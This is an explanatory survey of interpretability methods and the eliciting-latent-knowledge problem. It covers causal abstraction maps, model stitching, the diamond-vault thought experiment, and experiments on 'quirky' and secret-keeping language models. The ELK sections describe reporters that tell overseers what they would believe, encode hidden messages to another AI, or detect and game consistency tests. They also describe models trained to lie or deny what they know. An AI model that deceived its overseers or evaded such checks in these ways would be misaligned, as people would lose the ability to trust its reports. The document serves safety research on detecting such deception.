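The proposed algorithm has one variable for "hot" and one for "wet", and turns the light on if both are true. We use an interchange intervention to test whether $H_1$ corresponds to "hot". We run the network on a base input, say cold and wet, and a source input, hot and wet. Then we copy $H_1$ from the source run into the base run and let the network finish. In the algorithm, the same swap replaces "cold" with "hot", so the light comes on. In the network, $H_1$ is now 0.60 and $H_2$ is still 0.94. They add up to 1.54, and the light stays off.

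Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the algorithm and the network agree after the swap. Only this one of the 16 pairs fails, so the accuracy is 94%. But a light that never came on would still score 75%, because the algorithm turns it on for only four of the pairs.

The problem is the choice of coordinates. The network's first step rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating its state back by 20 degrees gives one coordinate for "hot" and one for "wet". If we swap one of these coordinates and then reapply the 20-degree rotation before the network continues, all 16 pairs agree.

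In a large network, nobody can find the right rotation by inspection, so Geiger and colleagues learn it with a method called distributed alignment search. They decide in advance how many of the rotated coordinates to give each variable in the algorithm. For each base and source pair, the program rotates both states, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.

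Even a perfect score can mislead about what the coordinates contain. Geiger and colleagues tested a language model that judged whether one sentence made another true, where the sentences differed in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They got 100% with a variable for whether the first word implies the second, but the coordinates actually held the two words rather than the relation between them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is represented.

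### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider allowing any invertible change of coordinates, not just rotations. They call this change of coordinates on one network's hidden states an "alignment map", which is a narrower sense of the term than the one used so far. Each of the algorithm's variables then has its own group of the new coordinates.

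They prove that a map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy exists whenever five conditions hold:

- We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images.
- Every layer keeps all inputs distinct. Some networks break this condition, but Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability 1, if its arithmetic is exact.
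- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it without a tie.
- The network is big enough. Each variable in the algorithm gets its own neuron, the neurons come in the same order as the algorithm's steps, and each layer has at least one neuron to spare.
- The network solves the task.

"Any algorithm" here means any algorithm that also solves the task, however little it resembles what the network does.

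The warning light shows how the proof works. A rival algorithm first checks whether "hot" and "wet" have the same answer, and turns the light on if they do and the machine is hot. Its output is always right, but the network never makes this comparison. To match the algorithm to the network anyway, we number the network's four ordinary states: 1 for cold and dry, 2 for hot and dry, 3 for cold and wet, and 4 for hot and wet. The map puts each state's number in both new coordinates, so the states become (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). We assign the first coordinate to the variable "same answer".

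Now suppose the base is hot and dry and the source is cold and dry. The source has the same answer twice, so after the swap the rival algorithm turns the light on. In the network, the swap produces (1, 2). The network never produces this pair in normal use, so the map can send it back to any hidden state we like. Only one combination of source and base produces this pair, so we can work out what the algorithm would do and pick a hidden state that turns the light on. We do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs, using a different hidden state for each so that the map stays invertible, and the network then matches the algorithm on all 16 swaps.

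The general proof does this layer by layer, and in effect the map runs the algorithm while the network only produces the output. Every ordinary state can get its own real number in every coordinate, because we can list the inputs and no two share a state. There are also enough hidden states to choose from, because if a state produces an output without a tie, so do all the states close to it.

Philosophers have long argued about whether, on a loose enough reading, a rock runs every computer program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) places the theorem in that debate. Many had assumed that stricter requirements, such as getting the effects of interventions right, would rule out such readings. The theorem shows that these requirements don't rule them out if the translation is unconstrained.

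### Matching networks that can't do the task

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. Sutter and colleagues tested this by comparing linear maps (rotations or reflections) with nonlinear maps built from invertible neural networks. They scored each map on swaps they had not used to train it.

In the main task, hierarchical equality, a small network receives four short lists of numbers. It should output "true" if the first two lists are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. With linear maps, the network matched this algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third, so a researcher might conclude that the two results are easiest to find early in the network. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this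 pattern disappeared. A nonlinear map even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing gives 50%.

Attempts to match an algorithm whose variable was a copy of the first list failed, staying at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small, because the hidden states do seem to contain the list.

The most telling experiment by Sutter and colleagues used two networks trained to follow known algorithms. Suppose that $a$, $b$ and $c$ each record whether two lists are equal. Then "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)" always gives the same result as "$b$ and ($a$ or $c$)", but the intermediate steps differ. One network was trained to use the first method and the other to use the second. With linear maps, in the layer where the training had placed the variables, the true algorithm scored about 100%, while the false one scored about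 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored at or near 100% in both networks.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to finish a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it answers with the other name. Only the two larger models learned this task. Yet a nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. This result goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover these untrained models because they don't solve the task.

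A random network can still give different sentences different hidden states, and a flexible map can use those differences to compute who is giving and who is receiving. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to the smallest random model, the error stayed level for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly, which looks more like the map learning the task than finding something already in the network.

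As a network trains, simpler maps can match it to an algorithm. The largest Pythia model began answering correctly around step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A four-layer map did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

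Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps alone may miss information that the network stores in another form, but we learn nothing from a match if we allow any map. We have no principle for deciding how much flexibility to allow between these extremes.

### Controls against empty matches

Testing a map on new data doesn't always expose an empty match. The random Pythia models scored 100% on sentences that the map had not seen in training, but those sentences reused names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model, while the trained one still scored 100% with a nonlinear map and fairly high with a linear one. This stricter test exposed the empty match, but it wouldn't expose every one, because a map can learn a general rule as well as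 memorise examples. In the experiment with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the test used newly drawn lists of random numbers, and the false algorithm still passed.

We can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and compare the scores. On the original test with Pythia, the eight-layer map scored as well before the model was trained as after, so its perfect score was no evidence about what the model had learned. With the two smaller models, the score was lower after training than before. This control works well when the score comes entirely from the map, but it doesn't help us choose between two algorithms that both match the trained network better than the untrained one.

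A related control keeps the trained network and replaces the algorithm with an arbitrary rule. If the map fits the arbitrary rule nearly as well as it fits the algorithm, the map is too flexible. Researchers developed such controls for probes, small programs that learn to read a property from a network's hidden states, and have since applied them to causal abstraction.

Another reply is to report accuracy for a range of maps, from simple to complex. This is more informative than a single score, and for Pythia it showed a real change during training. But suppose one algorithm reaches 90% with a linear map and another reaches 100% with a two-layer map. To choose between them, we would need to know how much more accuracy justifies an extra layer, and people who study probes have argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

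The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the construction in the proof. When we swap part of a state using a linear map, each source adds a fixed amount to the sum that controls the warning light. The amounts for "cold and dry" and "hot and wet" have the same total as the amounts for "hot and dry" and "cold and wet". Under the rival algorithm, with a hot and dry base, the first two sources must turn the light on and the other two must leave it off, which no linear map can do because the totals are equal.

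Restricting the maps to linear ones is justified only if networks store the relevant information linearly, and they don't always seem to. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. They also found that a linear map was sometimes more accurate on the task than the model itself, so even linear maps may add something that the model lacks.

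In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. They imagine a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Somebody adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but connects its output to nothing, so the model behaves as before.

Suppose this neuron holds −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, while another coordinate holds −1 for singular and 1 for plural and controls the verb. "The man" is then (−2, −1) and "the woman" is (2, −1). After a 45-degree rotation, the new coordinates are the sum and the difference of the original two, apart from a constant factor. If we take "the man" as the base and copy only the sum from "the woman", the sum becomes 1 and the difference stays at −1. The new state is (0, 1), which is plural, so the model writes "are".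 It looks as if the subject's gender controls the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. Here we could show that the rule is false without any swap, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman". That check would not help against a false algorithm that gets all the ordinary answers right.

The researchers found such false variables in models trained on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. How serious this is depends partly on what we mean by "uses". In an earlier dispute, Wu and others argued that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because it works through directions that the network normally ignores. *Parasite Features* concedes that it's hard to define when two directions in a real network are causally independent, so no simple test removes all such variables.

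### Joining half of one network to half of another

The same problem affects model stitching, a popular way of comparing two networks. Researchers connect the first layers of one network (the sender) to the last layers of another (the receiver) through a small trainable layer, usually a linear one, and train only that layer. If the joined network does the task as well as the receiver alone, people often conclude that the two networks represent similar information.

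*Model Stitching* (2023) raised the possibility that the joining layer could give the receiver representations unlike those it normally receives and still get high accuracy. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tried to produce such cases. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with every 0 on red, every 1 on green and so on. They joined a sender that had learned to classify by colour to a receiver that had learned to classify by shape. The joined network did better on the coloured digits than the receiver alone at every layer they tried.

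The colour network might still have carried some trace of the shapes, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They joined a sender trained on plain patches of colour to a receiver trained on grey digits. The joined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99% on its own digits. They also replaced the sender with random noise scattered around ten random centres, and this worked too. In another test, they joined a digit network to itself and trained the joining layer to turn every digit into the next one, so a picture of a 7 was classified as an 8. In the later layers, this worked as well as ordinary classification.

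The table shows results for larger networks. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The "stylised" network learned from versions of those photographs with misleading textures, which forced it to rely on shape. The first three columns of figures give the joined network's accuracy, in per cent, for each point at which Smith and colleagues joined the halves.

| Sender and receiver | Before the first block | Before the third block | Before the final layer | Receiver alone |
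|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to stylised | 58 | 62 | 74 | 60 |
| Stylised to ImageNet | 11 | 18 | 49 | 76 |
| ImageNet (10 categories) to birdsong | 15 | 25 | 88 | 78 |
| Clustered noise to ImageNet | 5 | 97 | 100 | 76 |

So not everything can be joined to everything, and joining the halves early often fails. A failure is hard to interpret, because it may only mean that training didn't find a good linear map.

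The successes are less surprising given that, in $d$ dimensions, some linear map always fits $d$ independent anchors. The last hidden layer of these large networks has 2,048 numbers, and there are at most 1,000 categories. If the sender's states form a tight cluster for each category, a linear map has enough freedom to send each cluster to a point where the receiver gives the desired answer. Smith and colleagues favour this explanation, and accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely around its centres.

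Stitching can measure whether two networks contain the same information about a given task, which is how *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity. On the coloured digits, colour and shape each determine the right answer, so translating from colour to shape has no transformation loss for that target. The paper requires good joining layers in both directions, which rules out the stylised and ImageNet networks in the table, since only one direction works. This requirement wouldn't reliably separate colour from shape, because Smith and colleagues also stitched successfully at some layers with the shape network as the sender.

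Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, recommend training the joining layer by direct matching instead of task loss matching. *KLAS* (2026), a paper on combining networks, describes both methods. Task loss matching, which Smith and colleagues used for these classifiers, trains the layer to produce right answers. Direct matching runs the same inputs through both networks and uses linear regression to bring the sender's translated states close to the receiver's own. Balogh and Jelasity find direct matching a good compromise between comparing only outputs and comparing only internal structure.

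Direct matching would stop several of the tricks above. If we join a network to itself this way, the best map leaves every state unchanged, so a 7 stays a 7. Random noise has no inputs in common with a network trained on photographs, so there is nothing to match. On the coloured digits, the map could learn to send red to the average state for a 0, and the joined network might still classify well. But the map couldn't recover how a particular 0 was written, and comparing the states would show this. However, direct matching needs anchors, which task loss matching doesn't.

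*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) agrees that the high scores are misleading and attributes them to invariances, the changes in an input that a network ignores. Ordinary stitching doesn't take these into account. In the coloured digits, colour and shape always change together, so accuracy can't show which one a network relies on. A 1 on a red background would distinguish the colour network from the shape network, because the colour network should treat it like a 0 and the shape network like any other 1.

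## Reading an AI's states in human concepts

People need a map from an AI's internal states to answers in their own language to find out what the AI has worked out. The map has to be flexible because people may ask about anything, but this flexibility means it can find matches that aren't there. It can also report what a person would believe instead of what the AI's state represents. Christiano and colleagues named the task of avoiding this second failure "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, and explain it with an imaginary vault.

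### The vault and its two reporters

The vault holds a diamond. Its defences are too complicated for the owners to operate, so an AI runs them. Like the camera-predicting model described earlier, the AI chooses actions based on the footage it predicts they will lead to. The part that makes these predictions is called the predictor.

The footage may look good only because a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The owners could install more cameras, but the AI would then search for plans that look good on those cameras too.

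Christiano and colleagues would rather use the predictor's internal state, which should represent the trick. They add a reporter, a second output that uses this state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The owners train the reporter on simple break-ins that they can follow, and hope that its answers will also be correct for break-ins that they can't.

Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "out of the country". A direct translator uses the predictor's variables to find the point where the diamond is, then picks the person's value that covers that point. This translator is an ordinary alignment map, and the theory of natural latents gives some reason to hope that one exists.

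A human simulator uses much less of the predictor's state. It takes only the actions and the footage, including the predicted part, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief. The table compares the two reporters' answers to "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | What people can label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
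| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a crooked picture | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a perfect picture | No | Yes | No reliable label |

### Why both get perfect scores

The argument that training can't tell the two reporters apart has five premises:

- The labels come from people who see the footage and the actions.
- These people label only the cases they are sure about, and they are always right about those.
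- The predictor is right about those cases too, so the direct translator answers them correctly.
- The human simulator gives the answer that a person watching would give, which in those cases is also correct.
- Training scores a reporter only by comparing its answers with the labels.

Both reporters therefore get a perfect score. Testing them on held-back labels doesn't help, for the same reason as with the map fitted only to daytime anchors. An anchor from a case where the camera misleads people would separate the reporters, but people can't label those cases.

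The second premise is too favourable to the direct translator. If misleading camera footage causes people to mislabel one case in a thousand, the human simulator copies their mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 99.9%. Even with perfect labels, training may select the human simulator because it is simpler or faster to compute.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test possible remedies with a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other looks for any possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a bad reporter. They set this standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI systems become more capable than people, leaving little time to find another.

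One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what really happened and can label it correctly, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer will make mistakes. But a reporter could simulate an observer who checks for every trick people can think of. That reporter would match the operator's labels and fail only when the AI used a trick people don't understand, such as an obscure effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory.

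AI assistants could teach people about such effects and so give them concepts they lack. But discovering regularities by training a network to predict well may take much less effort than discovering them through any process that also explains them. The predictor could then still use regularities that even the best-taught operator hasn't learned.

### Penalties on the reporter

Since both reporters match the labels, other remedies target how a reporter gets its answers, for example by penalising complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of variables. If the model of people takes a billion numbers to write down and the dictionary takes 100 million, the penalty favours the direct translator. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of people stays the same size. If a much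 bigger predictor needs a dictionary of two billion numbers, the penalty favours the human simulator.

A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, though a less serious one. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so a direct translator can reuse the result, while a human simulator has to infer it from the footage. If that inference is easy enough, it may still take less time than searching a huge predictor. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that cleverly chosen training questions would make the inference hard enough for this penalty to work.

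Another possible remedy is to penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the footage last, and a direct translator doesn't need it. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen, which later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the rip will be visible.

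In the counterexample, a thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that stage, the predictor hasn't worked out whether the theft will happen, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as the predictor is certain either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This shortcut gives correct answers throughout training, and the penalty favors it.

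We could also check a reporter's answers for consistency. If two break-ins are almost identical but only one is easy to see, a human simulator will report a theft only in that one, which should make people suspicious. But a more elaborate reporter could work out which answers would pass these checks, and this might take less computation than translating a very large predictor. Christiano and colleagues say this objection is far from conclusive, so consistency checks remain one of the more promising ideas.

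### Rewarding answers that vary

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main types. One was to reward reporters for answers that vary with the predictor's state. When two plans lead to the same footage but only one keeps the diamond safe, a human simulator gives the same answer for both, while a direct translator distinguishes them.

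The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, a number from which a program generates random choices. Suppose 100 plans lead to the same footage, the diamond is gone in five of them, and a person who saw the footage would put the chance of a trick at 5%. The reporter computes a number from the predictor's state and answers "no" whenever it falls in the lowest 5% of its range. Its answers vary about as much as the direct translator's, but on average it reports only one theft in twenty. It also keeps its perfect score in training, because people are certain there and it has nothing to randomise.

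One could instead require a reporter's answers to be useful to a second AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's state. Random answers are harder to use for this. But a reporter could encode a message to the second AI in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions only partly solves the problem, because whenever tampering is possible, many relevant facts can't be determined from the footage either.

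Another proposal was to penalise sudden changes in answers between similar states of the predictor. In a series of thefts, for example, a fake screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it is too fast for the camera. The direct translator's answers would barely change, but the human simulator's would switch suddenly from "stolen" to "safe". However, if the predictor stores information as sentences, adding "not" to one of them changes its state only slightly but changes the state's meaning a lot, so the direct translator's answers would also change suddenly.

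These counterexamples describe predictors that might exist, and several require the direct translator to be more complex than a model of a person. They don't show that training would produce bad reporters in practice. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later tried to avoid building a dictionary. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes explaining, from the predictor's internal workings, why it normally predicts that the diamond will stay on camera. If it predicts the same footage for some other reason, the owners should be suspicious. The approach lacks an adequate definition of an explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a more recent plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model and use that structure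 to estimate how the model will behave.

### Would a solution prove too much?

Some critics doubt that an automatic method could find a reliable reporter from a limited set of easy cases. Suppose such a method exists and guarantees that its reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't label. We can then add this case to the labelled set and run the method again, with a new predictor if necessary. If we answer "yes" whenever any reporter does, our "yes" answers are still always correct. As long as we can always find a suitable predictor, the process stops only when we can answer every case correctly.

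The critics find this implausible because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases depends on what people value. Suppose a robot operates on a dog, the question is whether the dog is healthy afterward, and one plan would turn it into its own mirror image. Its organs would look normal, but it would starve because its mirrored molecules couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. Labels for ordinary dogs and diamonds don't capture this difference. The reporter could give no answer in strange cases, but it would have to classify mirroring a dog as strange, unlike moving or turning it.

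One reply is that the first guarantee is unrealistic and that the process fails without it. If each round has a 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance that all the labels are still right falls to about 50% after 69 rounds. Using several reporters with different sensors would reduce the errors only if they didn't all make the same mistakes. Another reply is that repetition can't create information. Either the original labels already settled the distant cases, or the assumption that we can always find a suitable predictor supplies the missing information.

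The most convincing reply is that ELK doesn't require an answer to every case. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to clear questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A reporter could answer "unclear" to the rest, and the AI could choose only plans whose outcomes are clearly good. This doesn't fully resolve the mirrored dog case, since someone who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules would have no reason to call it unclear. The critics have no formal proof of impossibility. Their argument counts against a perfect guarantee for every concept, but is much weaker against a reporter that is reliable about diamonds.

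### Making the teacher's answers come out true

The other objection applies even if we could be sure of getting a translator instead of a human simulator. Training selects a way of reading the predictor's state that makes the teacher's answers true, and there may be many such readings. For example, a translator could take "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "something is sending the camera an image of the diamond". Under this reading, every label is true, and the translator reports the predictor's state accurately without using a model of a person. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a perfect picture of it in front of the camera, the translator still answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is in the vault.

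*ELK Thought Dump* treats semantics, the question of how to ascribe meaning, as central to ELK. Quine's linguist had the same difficulty in translating "gavagai". Gödel's completeness theorem makes the difficulty look worse, because it implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard (first-order) logic is true under some interpretation, provided there are enough objects to interpret them with. A reporter might even learn to construct a new interpretation for each set of answers that the teacher would give. This resembles the theorem on unrestricted maps, in which the map performed the computation that people attributed to the network.

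Asking more questions and preferring simple dictionaries would rule out many bad readings, such as reading "diamond" as "egg", which would soon lead to mistakes. But these measures would not rule out reading "diamond" as "what looks like a diamond on camera". That concept is also simple, and it matches all of the teacher's answers. When the camera fools the teacher, it matches them better than the correct reading does.

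A stronger reply uses the predictor's causal structure. We change its state just enough to flip the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. For instance, if the diamond is no longer in the vault, it should be somewhere else. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample here too, a reporter that checks one fixed part of the predictor's state for signs of interference. It would act as a human simulator unless it found some, in which case it would treat the interference as a coded description of the imagined change and answer as a person told about that change would. Writing such a code may require a smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's model of the vault, so the test could select this reporter.

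Another suggestion is to train the reporter on labels from experts who study how networks work internally, so that the labels depend on the predictor's structure and not only on the footage. The experts could begin early in training, when the predictor is simpler, and track each concept as it develops. Experts can't yet read large networks well enough to supply these labels, and the reporter would copy their mistakes.

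Keeping track of concepts may also fail if the predictor develops a completely new way of making predictions. The new method would have little influence at first, but a direct translator would immediately need a second dictionary for it. Using a human simulator for the new method might be easier, so training might produce one and then keep it as the new method replaced the old one.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

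To run experiments on ELK, researchers need a model whose answers differ from what its internal state represents, and they need to know the truth themselves. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such models by fine-tuning. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. In arithmetic, for example, a model given "Bob" should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should say that 25 + 31 is 66. They fine-tuned eight language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 quirky models.

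They then trained linear probes to read the right answer from the model's internal state. In the hardest test, they trained a probe only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The average score was 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one that had learned the truth from Alice's answers. The table shows how much of that gap several methods closed.

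| Method | Training questions | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Difference between average states, on the same pairs | Alice's easy questions | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | 15% |

The best method closed 75% of the gap, which corresponds to a score of just under 0.8. It closed 89% in a test that didn't also move from easy to hard questions. Results varied a lot between subjects. On the hardest test, the best method closed between 40% and 92% of the gap, excluding two sets where the gap was too small to measure reliably.

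Contrast-consistent search is a small version of the consistency remedy. It searches the model's state for a direction that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, and uses labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true". It did badly when its training questions included Bob's, probably because Bob's wrong answers are also consistent in this sense. The experiment also gives some support for avoiding variables the model computes late, since probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers were less predictable.

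Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection. They recorded the probes' readings at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the readings for new questions departed from them. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. The method could warn people not to trust an answer, though it doesn't reveal the right one. To use it, someone would have to choose how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm, and an honest answer to a hard question may look unusual too.

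These good results come from a favourable case. The training on Alice's questions rewarded each model for working out the truth, and the only alternative was Bob's mistaken rule. Nothing in the experiment rewarded a probe for reading off what a deceived person would believe. The experiment also needed questions with known answers, so it couldn't include a concept that people lack.

### Models trained to keep a secret

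More recent experiments use models trained to withhold information they use. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. The first hints at a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The second follows a coded instruction but refuses to reveal it. The third gives advice suited to the user's sex while denying that it knows the user's sex. In an earlier paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the same group recovered the secret word both with and without access to the model's internal states.

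The researchers gave a smaller language model, the auditor, various kinds of evidence and asked it to guess the secret. Some evidence came from inside the model with the secret. For example, the "logit lens" converts the state at a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Sparse autoencoders provided lists of active features. Both helped consistently, but the auditor did better with evidence from the model's text alone. One such method starts the model's reply with "My secret is:" and lets it continue. Another has the model write the user's next message.

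Cywiński and colleagues had only 300 training conversations for the secret word and 500 for the user's sex. Sets this small can leave artificial traces in a model's state, which could make the internal methods look too good, so the researchers mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation. But the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and people can easily put each secret into words. The experiment tests whether we can get past a refusal, which is a different problem from translating a concept. The vault's predictor poses the translation problem. It was trained only to predict footage, not to hide the theft, and nobody knows how to translate the rest of its state into human concepts.

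Some newer methods replace the linear probe with a reporter that could express far more. LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a separate decoder to interpret a model's internal states, while *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, with direct access to those states. These reporters need the same controls as other flexible maps.

To test for a human simulator, we need questions that people confidently get wrong. *MechELK* (2026) tests methods for reading internal states partly on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that models trained on human text tend to answer falsely. A stricter test would train the reporter only on labels from people who share the misconceptions, then score it against the truth. A direct translator should do better than those people on these questions, while a human simulator should repeat their mistakes. Even this test would use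 concepts that people already have, because someone has to know the right answers to score it.
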